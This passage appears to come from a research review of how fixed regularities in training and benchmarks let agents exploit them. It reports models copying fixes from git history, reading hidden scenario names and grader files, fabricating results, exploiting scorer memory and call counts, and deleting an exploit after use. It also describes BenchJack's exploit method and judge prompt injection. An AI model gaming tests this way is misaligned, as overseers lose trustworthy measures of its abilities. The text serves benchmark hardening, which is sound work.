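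When a curriculum adapts to the learner's success rate, the order of the tasks depends on the learner's behaviour. Suppose a curriculum replaces easy tasks with hard ones once the success rate exceeds 80%, and every solved task earns one point. A learner that can solve all the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones will soon move to the hard tasks and earn 30 points per 100 tasks. If it deliberately failed a quarter of the easy tasks, it would stay below the threshold and earn 75 points per 100 tasks.

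Ordinary reinforcement learning shouldn't teach a model to fail easy tasks in order to get easier ones later if each task is a separate episode. Failing lowers the reward for that episode, and the algorithm doesn't credit the failure for the easier tasks that follow. Training could favor holding back if an episode included several of the curriculum's decisions, or if a developer ran many learners and kept the one with the highest total reward. Ofria's organisms gained in a similar way, because selection acted on their descendants' later replication as well as on the test.

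A curriculum can also go wrong in a way that doesn't benefit the model. If the model answers a group of questions correctly by using a shortcut, it will appear to have mastered them, judging by its success rate, and the curriculum will stop using them before the model has learned the intended skill.

None of the experiments above measured whether a learner benefits from influencing its curriculum. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same sequence of tasks, with only the first copy's results determining which task comes next. If the first copy repeatedly failed easy tasks that the second solved, and received more total reward than a copy that moved on to the hard tasks, that would be evidence that it had learned to hold back.

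## Episodes that always start the same way or end at a known step

An agent can also exploit regularities within a single episode. If every episode starts in the same state and the environment always responds to actions in the same way, the agent can memorize a sequence of actions instead of learning a skill. If every episode ends at the same step, the agent can learn to behave differently just before the end.

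### Atari games and memorized actions

In the 2010s, many researchers tested reinforcement learning on games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. They used the Arcade Learning Environment, software that gives an agent the screen image and the score. The console had no source of randomness, so almost every game started in the same state each time, and the same actions always led to the same result.

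Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, used an algorithm called the Brute to measure how much an agent can gain when episodes don't vary. The Brute stores its past histories, replays the most rewarding one, and occasionally tries a random action in search of something better, all without interpreting the screen. Because the same actions always produce the same result, a single try shows exactly what a sequence of actions earns. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

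Machado and colleagues then introduced *sticky actions*. At every time step, the environment ignores the agent's new action with a probability of 25% and repeats the previous one. The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that chooses actions from the screen:

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
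| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game, while DQN never lost more than 11%. The Brute had ranked first in Asterix and Space Invaders on the normal version of the test.

A memorized sequence fails because its timing goes wrong. If the sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change takes effect on time is 0.75^20, or 0.3%. An agent that watches the screen can correct for a late action, but the Brute soon reaches a situation it has not stored.

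Random starts are a weaker remedy. In one version, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps at the beginning, so a single fixed list of actions no longer works. But the game is still deterministic after the wait, so an algorithm like the Brute can store one good sequence for each starting state. In Freeway, the initial wait has no effect.

*Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for reinforcement learning research, found that sticky actions typically lowered the scores of DQN and a stronger successor, Rainbow, although Rainbow stayed ahead. These agents may have been relying partly on the determinism, or the games may simply be harder with unreliable controls, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

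### How many levels it takes to stop memorization

Sticky actions disrupt the timing of a sequence but don't change a level's layout, so an agent can still learn where the exit of a particular maze is. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* cites a study in which agents memorized mazes despite sticky actions and random starts. In the paper's own experiments with the platform game CoinRun, however, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones improved performance on new levels, so the benefit of this kind of noise depends on the game.

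A more direct remedy is to generate many levels. Researchers can then train an agent on a fixed number of them, test it on new ones, and use the gap between its training and test scores to measure memorization. In CoinRun, the gap was substantial with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeable with 16,000. Agents did best when every episode had a new level, for a total of about two million levels during training.

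*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended this to 16 games and training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted to small sets in almost every game, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain point also raised scores on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that agents learn skills on the easier levels in a large set that help them with the harder ones.

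The researchers also trained an agent on levels that always came in the same order. The agent started each episode on level 1, moved to the next level when it succeeded, and returned to level 1 when it failed. It rarely got past level 20. Its training score rose steadily, which looked like progress, but tests with the levels in random order showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

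These thresholds vary with network size. Larger networks did better on new levels after training on the same 500, even though they have more room to memorize. Adding more levels does not remove a regularity that all of them share, such as the coin always being at the right-hand end in CoinRun.

### A robot hand that worked out its own physics

Randomization can also give a model something new to learn. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a policy, entirely in simulation, to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand. A standard program worked out the moves, so the policy only had to carry them out.

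No simulation matches a real hand exactly, so the researchers randomly chose new physical settings for each episode and widened the ranges as the policy improved. By the end, the cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s² (Earth's is 9.8). The policy received no direct information about these settings, but it had a memory, an internal state that persisted within each episode. On the real hand, the best version completed a full 43-step scramble in two of ten trials.

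The researchers then looked for signs that the policy was identifying the settings during a trial. In each of 10,000 simulated trials, it attempted 50 cube flips in a row. The first flip was the slowest, and later flips settled at about four seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds faster. The averages cover only trials that reached 50 flips, so the improvement can't come from difficult settings dropping out.

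When Akkaya and colleagues wiped the policy's memory after the tenth and thirtieth flips, the next flip took longer, and then the policy sped up again. The same happened when they changed the physics instead. In that case the policy also failed more often, probably because it was still acting on the old physics.

A simple classifier could also predict some of the settings from the memory. At the start of an episode, its predictions of whether the cube was larger or smaller than average were close to chance. Over about the first ten seconds, its accuracy rose to more than 80%. For the cube's mass, it reached only 50–60%, perhaps because mass matters less for this task.

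Randomizing a setting between episodes keeps training from building one value into the weights. But if the setting stays the same within each episode, training rewards a policy that works out the value and uses it. Designers want a robot to do this, but in a test it can defeat the purpose of randomizing.

Suppose someone draws one letter from A to D at random for each twenty-question quiz and makes it the correct answer to every question. Always answering with the same letter, such as C, averages 25% across many quizzes. But if the test taker learns after each question whether its answer was right, it can try the letters in turn until it finds the correct one, then repeat that letter. It gets 1.5 questions wrong on average, so its average score is 18.5 out of 20, or 92.5%. Drawing a new letter for every question lowers the expected score to 5 out of 20.

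### Agents with and without a clock

Episode length raises a different problem, because a time limit can be either part of the task, as in a football match, or a convenience that lets a researcher restart the simulation and collect more varied experience.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with a small grid. An agent earns 50 points for reaching one corner and 20 for reaching the opposite corner. It loses one point for each move but none for staying put, and the episode ends after three steps. The agent starts in a random cell and learns to estimate the future reward from each cell, with each step of delay reducing a reward by 1%.

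Consider an agent that doesn't see the clock. A cell next to the 50-point corner is worth 50 − 1 = 49. From any cell further away, the episode continues after about two thirds of moves, so the agent's estimate is

value = −1 + (2/3) × 0.99 × (value of the best neighbouring cell)

This gives 31.3 for a cell two steps from the corner, 19.7 for three steps and 12.0 for four. The last figure is wrong, because the agent can't cover four steps in three moves. It makes this mistake because it has only one estimate for each cell. A cell three steps from the corner is valuable with three moves left, but an agent that comes from further away arrives there with only two.

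The second agent's input includes the time remaining, and it keeps a separate estimate for each number of remaining steps, so it doesn't make this mistake. The third agent's input doesn't include the time, but the researchers trained it with a method called *partial-episode bootstrapping*. When time runs out, the algorithm adds the estimated value of the cell the agent has reached, as if the episode were going to continue, instead of treating the future as worth zero.

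The table shows what each agent does four steps from the 50-point corner, when the other corner is also out of reach:

| Agent | Estimated value of setting out | Decision | Points if time runs out after three moves | Points with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clock | 12.0 | Set out | −3 | 46 |
| Clock | −1 or less | Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Trained past the cut-off | 44.6 | Set out | −3 | 46 |

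The agent with the clock is right if the time limit is part of the task, but if the limit is only a convenience, the agent trained past the cut-off is right. The agent without a clock seems to do as well here as the one trained past the cut-off, but it always heads for the nearest goal, so near the other corner it takes 20 points when it could walk on to the goal worth 50.

An agent with a clock can also learn to exploit the end of an episode. In another of Pardo and colleagues' examples, jumping earns one point but lands the agent in a trap, where it loses one point for every further step. The best policy without a clock is never to jump, but an agent with a clock waits until the last step to jump and so avoids the penalty.

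Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. An agent that could see a 300-step limit learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, though it would have fallen if the simulation had continued. Another agent, trained on episodes of only 200 steps but made to account for rewards beyond the cut-off, kept hopping for at least a million steps.

Leaving the clock out of an agent's observations doesn't reliably hide the time limit. If every episode has the same length, an agent with memory can count the steps, and one without memory may be able to judge the time from how far it has travelled. When the starting state is also fixed and nothing is random, the time alone is enough to choose the best action, so an agent can follow a fixed sequence of actions and ignore everything else it observes, as the Brute did.

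### Why a known last round undermines cooperation

When two players know which round of a game is the last, that knowledge can change how they play every earlier round. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the most common payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

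Suppose two players play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and both know there are ten. In round 10, defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a player who cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 against one who defects. No later rounds remain in which to punish a defector, so both defect. In round 9, both know that they will defect in round 10 whatever happens now, so cooperating has no future benefit and they defect again. The same argument applies to each earlier round, so each player ends up with 10 points instead of the 30 they would have earned if both had always cooperated. This argument is called *backward induction*, and *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives the same proof for a game in which one player pays to help another.

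The argument depends on both players reasoning this way and expecting each other to do so. Against an opponent who cooperates until someone defects, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points.

Now suppose that there is no fixed end, and that after each round the game continues with probability δ. Both players cooperate until the other defects, and defect forever after that. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

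3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets 5 points once and 1 point in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least one half. Cooperation is then possible but not guaranteed, because two players who expect each other to defect have no reason to cooperate.

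Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments with these payoffs in which language models played each other and classic strategies. The prompt stated the chance that the game would end after each round. For the three chances they used, the formulas give:

| Chance of ending | Keep cooperating | Defect from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 points | 14 points |
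| 25% | 12 points | 8 points |
| 75% | 4 points | 5.3 points |

The models often discussed how long the game might last in the nearly 32,000 explanations they wrote for their moves, but they didn't always draw the right conclusion. In one example, a Gemini model cited a 25% chance of the game ending as a reason to maximize its short-term points, although cooperating with a willing partner is still worthwhile at that level.

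### Language models in the last round

Language models vary greatly in whether they act on a known last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in ten-round games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round 1 and more than 54% of the time through round 9, then not at all in round 10. This is close to the 32-point plan, not to full backward induction. Another group of models still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round and cited fairness and mutual benefit in their reasoning. Human players typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round.

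*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports a more gradual decline in cooperation. Two Gemini agents played firms that each chose how much to produce, and a higher total lowered the profit per unit. They started at 5 units each, which earned each agent 25 points per round, and gradually cut production to 3.75 each, which earned each 28.1. In round 9 of 10, one agent raised its output to 4.5. In the last round, an agent produced 5.25, the most profitable response to 4.5. The agents counted the remaining rounds in their written reasoning. The evidence comes from a few illustrative games, so it shows that models can reason this way but not how often they do.

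Smaller models seem to respond to whether a game has a fixed length without keeping track of the round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a game where four players could each put up to 20 tokens into a shared pot. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had an indefinite length than when it had a fixed one. But when the prompt pointed out the final round, the model contributed its usual amount at all but one of the temperature settings (temperature controls how random its choices are). Over ten rounds, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average.

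Capability may explain much of the conflict, since the models that defected in the last round of Affonso's test were much stronger than Teo's. But some models in Affonso's test kept cooperating, and if they did so because they valued fairness, capability can't be the whole explanation. Affonso notes that these models may simply not have applied backward induction.

Models can also carry expectations about the end of a game from one game to another. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four models play several short games, including two three-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.1 summarized the lessons, which the researchers added to the prompt for a ten-round game with a shared pot. One agent cited the earlier games as a reason to defect from round 1. Average payoffs were 27.4% lower than for agents that had played no earlier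 games. When the researchers replaced the lessons with bland advice, payoffs were higher than for agents with no earlier games, so the content of the lessons caused the drop.

In a longer and less structured setting, misconduct fell over time. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. They classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims but also for price-fixing proposals, manipulation or threats. The odds that an email was misaligned fell by about 10% every 30 days, which over a full year would reduce them to about a quarter of their starting level. The researchers had expected misaligned emails to become more common towards the end.

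This conflicts less with the last-round defections than it seems to. Li and colleagues estimated one steady trend for the whole year, which could hide a rise in the final days. Many of the false claims may have been mistakes, and a price-fixing deal is worth less when there is little time left to profit from it. The agents may also have tested each other early on, then settled into a routine. Bankruptcies among the worst offenders can't fully explain the decline, because it also appeared within individual agents' records.

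### Horizons that players never saw

Backward induction applies only if the players know when the game ends, and researchers can be mistaken about what their prompts reveal. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier study of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They had originally written that the number of rounds was random, with an upper limit that the players knew, and had compared the models with the prediction that they should always defect. But every game had 15 rounds, and the prompt gave the current round number but no information about when the game would end.

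The models cooperated in 89–95% of valid responses, through to round 15. Cooperation can be rational in the game they actually played, though it looked irrational in the first version, so we can't tell from this result whether the models can reason backwards from a known end.

Other researchers hide when the game will end. The games in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) last 30 rounds, but the prompt mentions only a good chance that the game will continue. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) sets a limit of ten periods in the code but leaves it out of the prompt. This works as long as the players have not played earlier games. If a developer trained a model on thousands of such games, the model could learn their length from the rewards, much as Pardo and colleagues' agents could have counted steps.

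Giving each game a random length helps, but the distribution matters. Suppose every length from 11 to 20 rounds is equally likely. The chance that the current round is the last is 10% in round 11, 50% in round 19 and 100% in round 20. Players who know this will defect in round 20 if they reach it, and backward induction starts again from there. If the game instead ends with the same probability after every round, knowing how many rounds have been played doesn't help players predict how many are left.

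### Token limits

A token limit is another kind of time limit for a language model. Pechon-Elkins and Chun's harness allowed 1,024 tokens per response, which caused some models to return empty answers. The software silently replaced each missing move with a fixed one. This invalidated the published profile of one model, Kimi K2, and affected the measurements in every game. In a word-matching game, 35.7% of the recorded moves came from cut-off responses rather than the models' choices.

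Pardo and colleagues' distinction also applies to token limits. If users will face the same limit, it is part of the task, and a model can plan better if it knows how many tokens remain. If a developer cuts off long responses only to save compute during training, and scores them as wrong, the model has an incentive to rush its answers that no longer applies once it has more room.

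## Agent benchmarks in which every task shares the same leak

The tasks in a benchmark share more than time limits and token limits. Designers of agent benchmarks usually write one template and fill it in hundreds of times. Each task has a container (an isolated copy of an operating system for the agent to work in), a folder of files, written instructions, a set of tests, and a program that runs the tests and records a score. The files and instructions change from task to task, but the harness assembles and scores every task in the same way.

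In each task of SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, the agent gets a real bug report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also gets the project's code from just before its developers fixed the bug. The agent edits the code, and the scorer checks whether tests that used to fail now pass. SWE-bench Verified has 500 such tasks, and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, has 731.

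If the template leaves the solution somewhere in the container, it does so in every task. Unlike in always-A training, the answer differs from task to task, but the agent can find it in the same place each time. Random guessing would almost never fix a bug, so always looking in that place could raise an agent's score from near 0% to near 100%.

Shuffling the tasks doesn't reduce this gain, because each task contains the leak and an agent can use it without remembering other tasks.

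### Fixes left in a project's history

Programmers track changes to code with git, which stores each saved version of a project as a commit. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's original setup only reset the files to the commit before the bug fix. Later commits can remain in storage after a reset, so an agent can list them, find the fix and copy it.

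The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a public bug report showing that the model got about a quarter of its correct answers, worth about 20 percentage points, by copying fixes from the commit history. Without the leak, it would have scored between 61% and 81%, depending on how many of those bugs it could have fixed on its own.

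A later comparison suggests that when a model copies a fix, it could often have solved the task without copying. Jain, at the AI code editor company Cursor, used an agent to review runs on SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of the tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max solved, it had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. After Jain sealed the git history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

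If the review covered the run that scored 87.1%, copied fixes made up about 55 points of that score. The score fell by only 14 points when Jain closed both routes, so Opus could apparently solve about three quarters of the tasks where it had copied a fix without copying. Because Jain closed both routes at once, the results don't show how much each contributed.

Vaughan (2026) reports a similar gap of 21.5 points for another model, GLM-5.2, in the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*. Vaughan also points out that copying makes a model look cheaper to run, because it takes far fewer tokens than finding and testing a fix. OpenAI reports that frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Copying could explain part of that rise, unless developers had closed the leak before running the benchmark.

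Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two coding models, found that all four of its agent benchmarks allowed copying to some degree, from either the git history or the web. Poolside removed the later git history from the test containers, then had a language model and human reviewers check its runs, and they found no significant reward hacking. This is good evidence for the reported scores, but it doesn't show that the models would have ignored the leak, because the runs took place after the history was removed.

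*Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models copied existing solutions. On one SWE-bench task, a model opened the commit that contained the fix and changed its own code to match. Agents also copied solutions while training in CodeWorld, an environment where they add features to existing software. Copies of the finished code remained in build folders and caches. In one early training run, agents took code from these copies in 12.3% of all attempts and in 42.8% of the attempts that earned a reward.

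A leak is more harmful in training than in a test, because reinforcement learning can teach a model the habit of searching for leftover answers. Zhang and colleagues removed the copies and the git history that exposed fixes.

Developers have repaired the containers in different ways. Poolside deleted all history after the starting commit from SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety moved the history to a hidden folder, gave the agent a new repository with a single commit, and restored the original only for scoring. It also blocked GitHub's addresses. Deleting the history is safer than hiding it, because an agent that searches the whole disk might find a hidden folder. The Center warns that the official containers may still be unpatched, so two scores on SWE-Bench Pro may not be comparable even if both developers used the same tasks.

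### A scenario's name and a grader's index

A leak can be much smaller than a complete solution. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents design drones for dangerous missions. They send out small batches, see the damage to the drones that return, and submit a final design, which the benchmark tests on 1,000 drones. Each of the 14 scenarios has a hidden mechanism that makes the obvious conclusion wrong. In one group of scenarios, a working antenna makes a drone easier for the enemy to detect, so protecting the antenna is a mistake.

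When an agent asked which actions were available, the game's interface also returned the scenario's internal name. One name was "deployment_zone_trap_env_shift", from which an agent correctly inferred that the scenario contained a trap and that conditions would change before the final test. The agent had collected no data that showed this.

Chen and colleagues found that 13 models repeated the hidden name in their final reports in 20% (Grok-4.20) to 62% (GLM-5.1) of trials. On those trials, the survival rate was on average 18.5 points higher than after the researchers hid the name. Counting repetitions is only a rough measure of use, because an agent can use a name without repeating it, or repeat it without using it.

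Better designs alone also can't easily explain the size of the gain. GLM-5.1's survival rate on these trials was 94%, although the best possible designs should achieve only 78–85%. With 1,000 drones, luck would typically move the result by about one point, so either something else contributed or the figure is wrong.

Looking for leaks didn't always help. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had wider access to its container, found parts of the interface meant for administrators and read the scenario's settings. It spent so many steps on this that many of its runs ended without a valid design. Chen and colleagues blocked the agents' access to the administrators' functions, hid the scenario names, and collected the paper's main results with the repaired version.

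*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a similar leak in a file. The agent receives a 50 MB log from an online service and has to list the IDs of requests that match certain times and error codes. An honest solution takes about eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the task folder and found an index file that the instructions didn't mention. The grader used this file, and it already contained the correct IDs. The model copied them into its answer in two tool calls.

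Giving the index file a random name would not have prevented this, because the agent found it by listing the folder.

### Leaks in the order of scoring

Some leaks come from the order in which a scorer carries out its steps. They are a particular problem when the task is to write a fast program, because the scorer has to run the program many times and compare it with a slower reference version.

Suppose the scorer runs the reference version first, releases the memory that held the result, and then runs the model's program. The released memory still contains the correct result. If the model's program requests a block of the same size, it may receive that memory and can then pass the check by returning the contents unchanged.

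In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote GPU kernels, small programs for graphics chips, and claimed that many ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. Outside users found that some of the results were false. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company later released robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions.

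Models can also exploit the way a scorer measures speed. Suppose a scorer runs a program 100 times on the same input and averages the times. A program that repeats the computation on every run takes 10 milliseconds each time. A program that stores its first result and returns it in 0.01 milliseconds on the other 99 runs averages 0.11 milliseconds, so it appears 91 times faster. "CUDA-L1: Improving CUDA Optimization via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning" (2025) reports that its system, which learned to write kernels, sometimes stored results this way.

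A program can also count how often the scorer has called it. ImpossibleBench, which Zhong and colleagues published in 2025, consists of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. In one version, two tests use the same input but require different outputs. Some models passed by writing programs that counted the calls and returned a different output each time. The same method would work on a kernel benchmark that checks the result of only the first call and then times the later calls.

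Randomizing inside the scorer helps here, unlike shuffling the tasks. If every timed run has a new random input, a stored result is useless. The scorer can also check the outputs of randomly chosen timed runs. If a program returns a wrong result in half of its timed runs, five random checks will catch it about 97% of the time. The simplest remedy for leftover memory is to run the model's program before the reference version or in a separate process.

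### An audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to look for such flaws before anyone runs a benchmark. The agent reads the benchmark's code, identifies which data the scorer accepts without checking, and writes an exploit, a program that earns a high score without doing the tasks. The exploit must go through the official scoring process and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

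In May 2026, they reported the results for ten benchmarks with a total of 8,614 tasks. They had chosen benchmarks that leading developers use regularly, along with some of the newest coding benchmarks. BenchJack found 219 flaws, which the researchers divided into eight classes:

| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the scorer share an environment or a process |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
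| Code execution in the scorer | The scorer runs data that the agent controls |
| Prompt injection | Text in the agent's answer manipulates a language model that acts as judge |
| Weak string matching | An answer passes because it contains the expected words |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The agent can earn full marks for something easier than the task |
| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer accepts results that the agent can alter |
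| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it doesn't need, such as administrator rights |

BenchJack's exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. The score was below 90% on the tenth, AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task.

Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and those that affected every task produced these scores. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the scorer restored the official test files before running them but kept other files that the agent had added. An agent could add a settings file that the testing software loads automatically, and nine lines in that file could make the software report that every test had passed.

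Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but when the researchers ran BenchJack again, it found new ones. The share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, were still highly vulnerable. A small patch can block one exploit, but it can't separate an agent and a scorer that share a process.

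Three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of hackable tasks to under 10% on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. It reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, which test the use of websites and desktop software. The researchers had picked the four benchmarks because they held up better in the first round, so the others would probably be harder to repair.

A count of zero also means only that BenchJack found no further exploits. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) compared BenchJack with their own tool of the same name on three benchmarks where people had already identified the exploits. Depending on the benchmark, BenchJack found 23% to 94% of them and BenchShield found 77% to 100%.

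### What agents do unprompted

Agents don't necessarily use an exploit, even if it works on every task. BenchJack had instructions to find flaws and could read the scorer's code, but an ordinary agent is asked to solve a task and may never look for a leak.

In a Terminal-Bench 3 task described by Zheng and colleagues, agents had to work out which telecom records referred to the same customer. One agent wrote a program to compare the records. Another found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden labels and converted them into the required format. Both received full marks, although only the second cheated. The task was equally vulnerable in both cases.

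The Reward Hacking Benchmark measures how often agents take a shortcut when an honest solution is available. Thaman built tasks that contained natural-looking shortcuts and gave them to 13 models. The instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. Each model attempted 180 tasks, 40 of them separate and the rest in 35 chains of one to seven tasks.

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. These rates match 25 exploits in 180 tasks for R1-Zero and one for V3. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. Claude may still exploit tasks occasionally, since a model that did so on 1% of tasks would have about a 16% chance of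 getting through 180 without an exploit.

BenchShield's much worse figures come from a different kind of sample. Zheng and colleagues had people label 456 of more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks, and 69% of the labeled runs contained reward hacking. The collection includes exploits that researchers deliberately elicited as well as ones that occurred naturally, so the 69% isn't an estimate for ordinary runs. It corresponds to about 315 runs, or 1% of the 31,000.

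Jain's 63% is different again because it is a share of successful runs by one model, Opus 4.8, on one benchmark with a known leak. As a share of all tasks, it would be about 55%, still four times the highest rate in Thaman's tests. One likely reason is that Opus 4.8 is newer than the models Thaman tested, and Jain found that more capable models were more resourceful at finding answers. Stronger models also generally repeated the hidden name more often in CausalGame. Low rates in older models are therefore weak evidence that a leak is harmless today.

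### Other remedies compared with randomization

Randomization works against a test taker who has to guess, but an agent with access to the disk can look instead. If a designer moved a leaked solution to one of 1,000 folders at random, the agent could search all of them with a single command. Other remedies stop the agent from reaching the answer, or reveal that it did, but each has gaps:

| Remedy | A shortcut it stops | A shortcut it misses |
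|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | Returning a stored result | Looking up the fix |
| Removing leftover material | Copying from the git history | Downloading the same fix from the web |
| Isolating the scorer | Reading the scorer's memory | Submitting settings that turn off a check |
| Recomputing on hidden data | Making up results | Copying correct results |
| Reviewing runs | Downloading hidden labels | Actions missing from the record |

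Removing leftover material takes little effort and often works. Thaman's changes to the test environment, which included blocking access to the grader's files, lowered the average exploit rate from about 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' success rate. In the log task, o3 found the IDs legitimately once the index file was removed.

Isolation is less reliable when the agent's submission can change how the scorer works. Another task in Terminal-Bench 3 required a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The scorer was separate from the agent and rebuilt the submitted project from scratch. But the project included a setting that turned off Lean's central check, so the scorer accepted an invalid proof. Zheng and colleagues examined six common forms of isolation and found that giving the scorer a separate environment removed most of the structural weaknesses. None of the six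 helped when a scorer gave credit after an error or when its tests were too weak for the intended task.

Recomputing results on hidden data is a good way to catch false ones. In another of Thaman's tasks, agents had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. The visible checker tested only whether the report contained three numbers and whether a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker, made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. The grader exposed this when it recomputed the results. But the same method marked o3's answer to the log task as correct, because the IDs it had copied were correct. Thaman detected that shortcut only because the benchmark also recorded which files the agent had opened.

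How well reviewers can detect cheating in a run therefore depends on what the designer records. BenchShield identified reward hacking with 96% accuracy when it used records from the surrounding infrastructure, compared with 36% for a detector that read only the agent's transcript. Inspecting the final files may not be enough either, since Wang and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview deleted an exploit after running it. Some cases remain unclear even with a complete record, because downloading a file can be legitimate research in one task and cheating in another. Reviewers can judge these cases consistently only if the designer has specified which sources an agent may use.

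## Agents that learn from earlier tasks or recognise the benchmark

Some regularities help only an agent that can compare one task with another. Suppose every task requires a document that is always in the same folder. An agent without memory has to search for it each time, but one that remembers where it found the document can go straight to that folder in later tasks.

Memory lets an agent learn across tasks as if they were one long episode, much as the robot hand's memory let it work out a cube's size during a trial. The agent can keep earlier attempts in its context, or store them elsewhere and retrieve the ones that seem relevant. Shuffling the tasks doesn't remove the advantage, because they all still use the same folder, but choosing a new random folder for each task does.

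### A stream of related tasks

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, measured how much an agent gains from this kind of memory. They took 109 tasks from four existing benchmarks, choosing tasks that share an environment, and gave each set to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, in five random orders. The agent made 16 separate attempts at each task, and only these counted towards its score. Only afterwards could it add an attempt to its context, including the environment's responses and the grader's feedback. Any learning reflected in a task's score therefore came from earlier tasks.

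The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded:

| Environment | Tasks | No memory | Past attempts in context | Past attempts and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug reports for one Python library, xarray | 22 | 13.4% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| File tasks in a set of simulated apps | 21 | 57.7% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Measurements in a simulated laboratory | 22 | 15.6% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Faulty queries to one financial database | 44 | 28.5% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
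| Average | | 28.8% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

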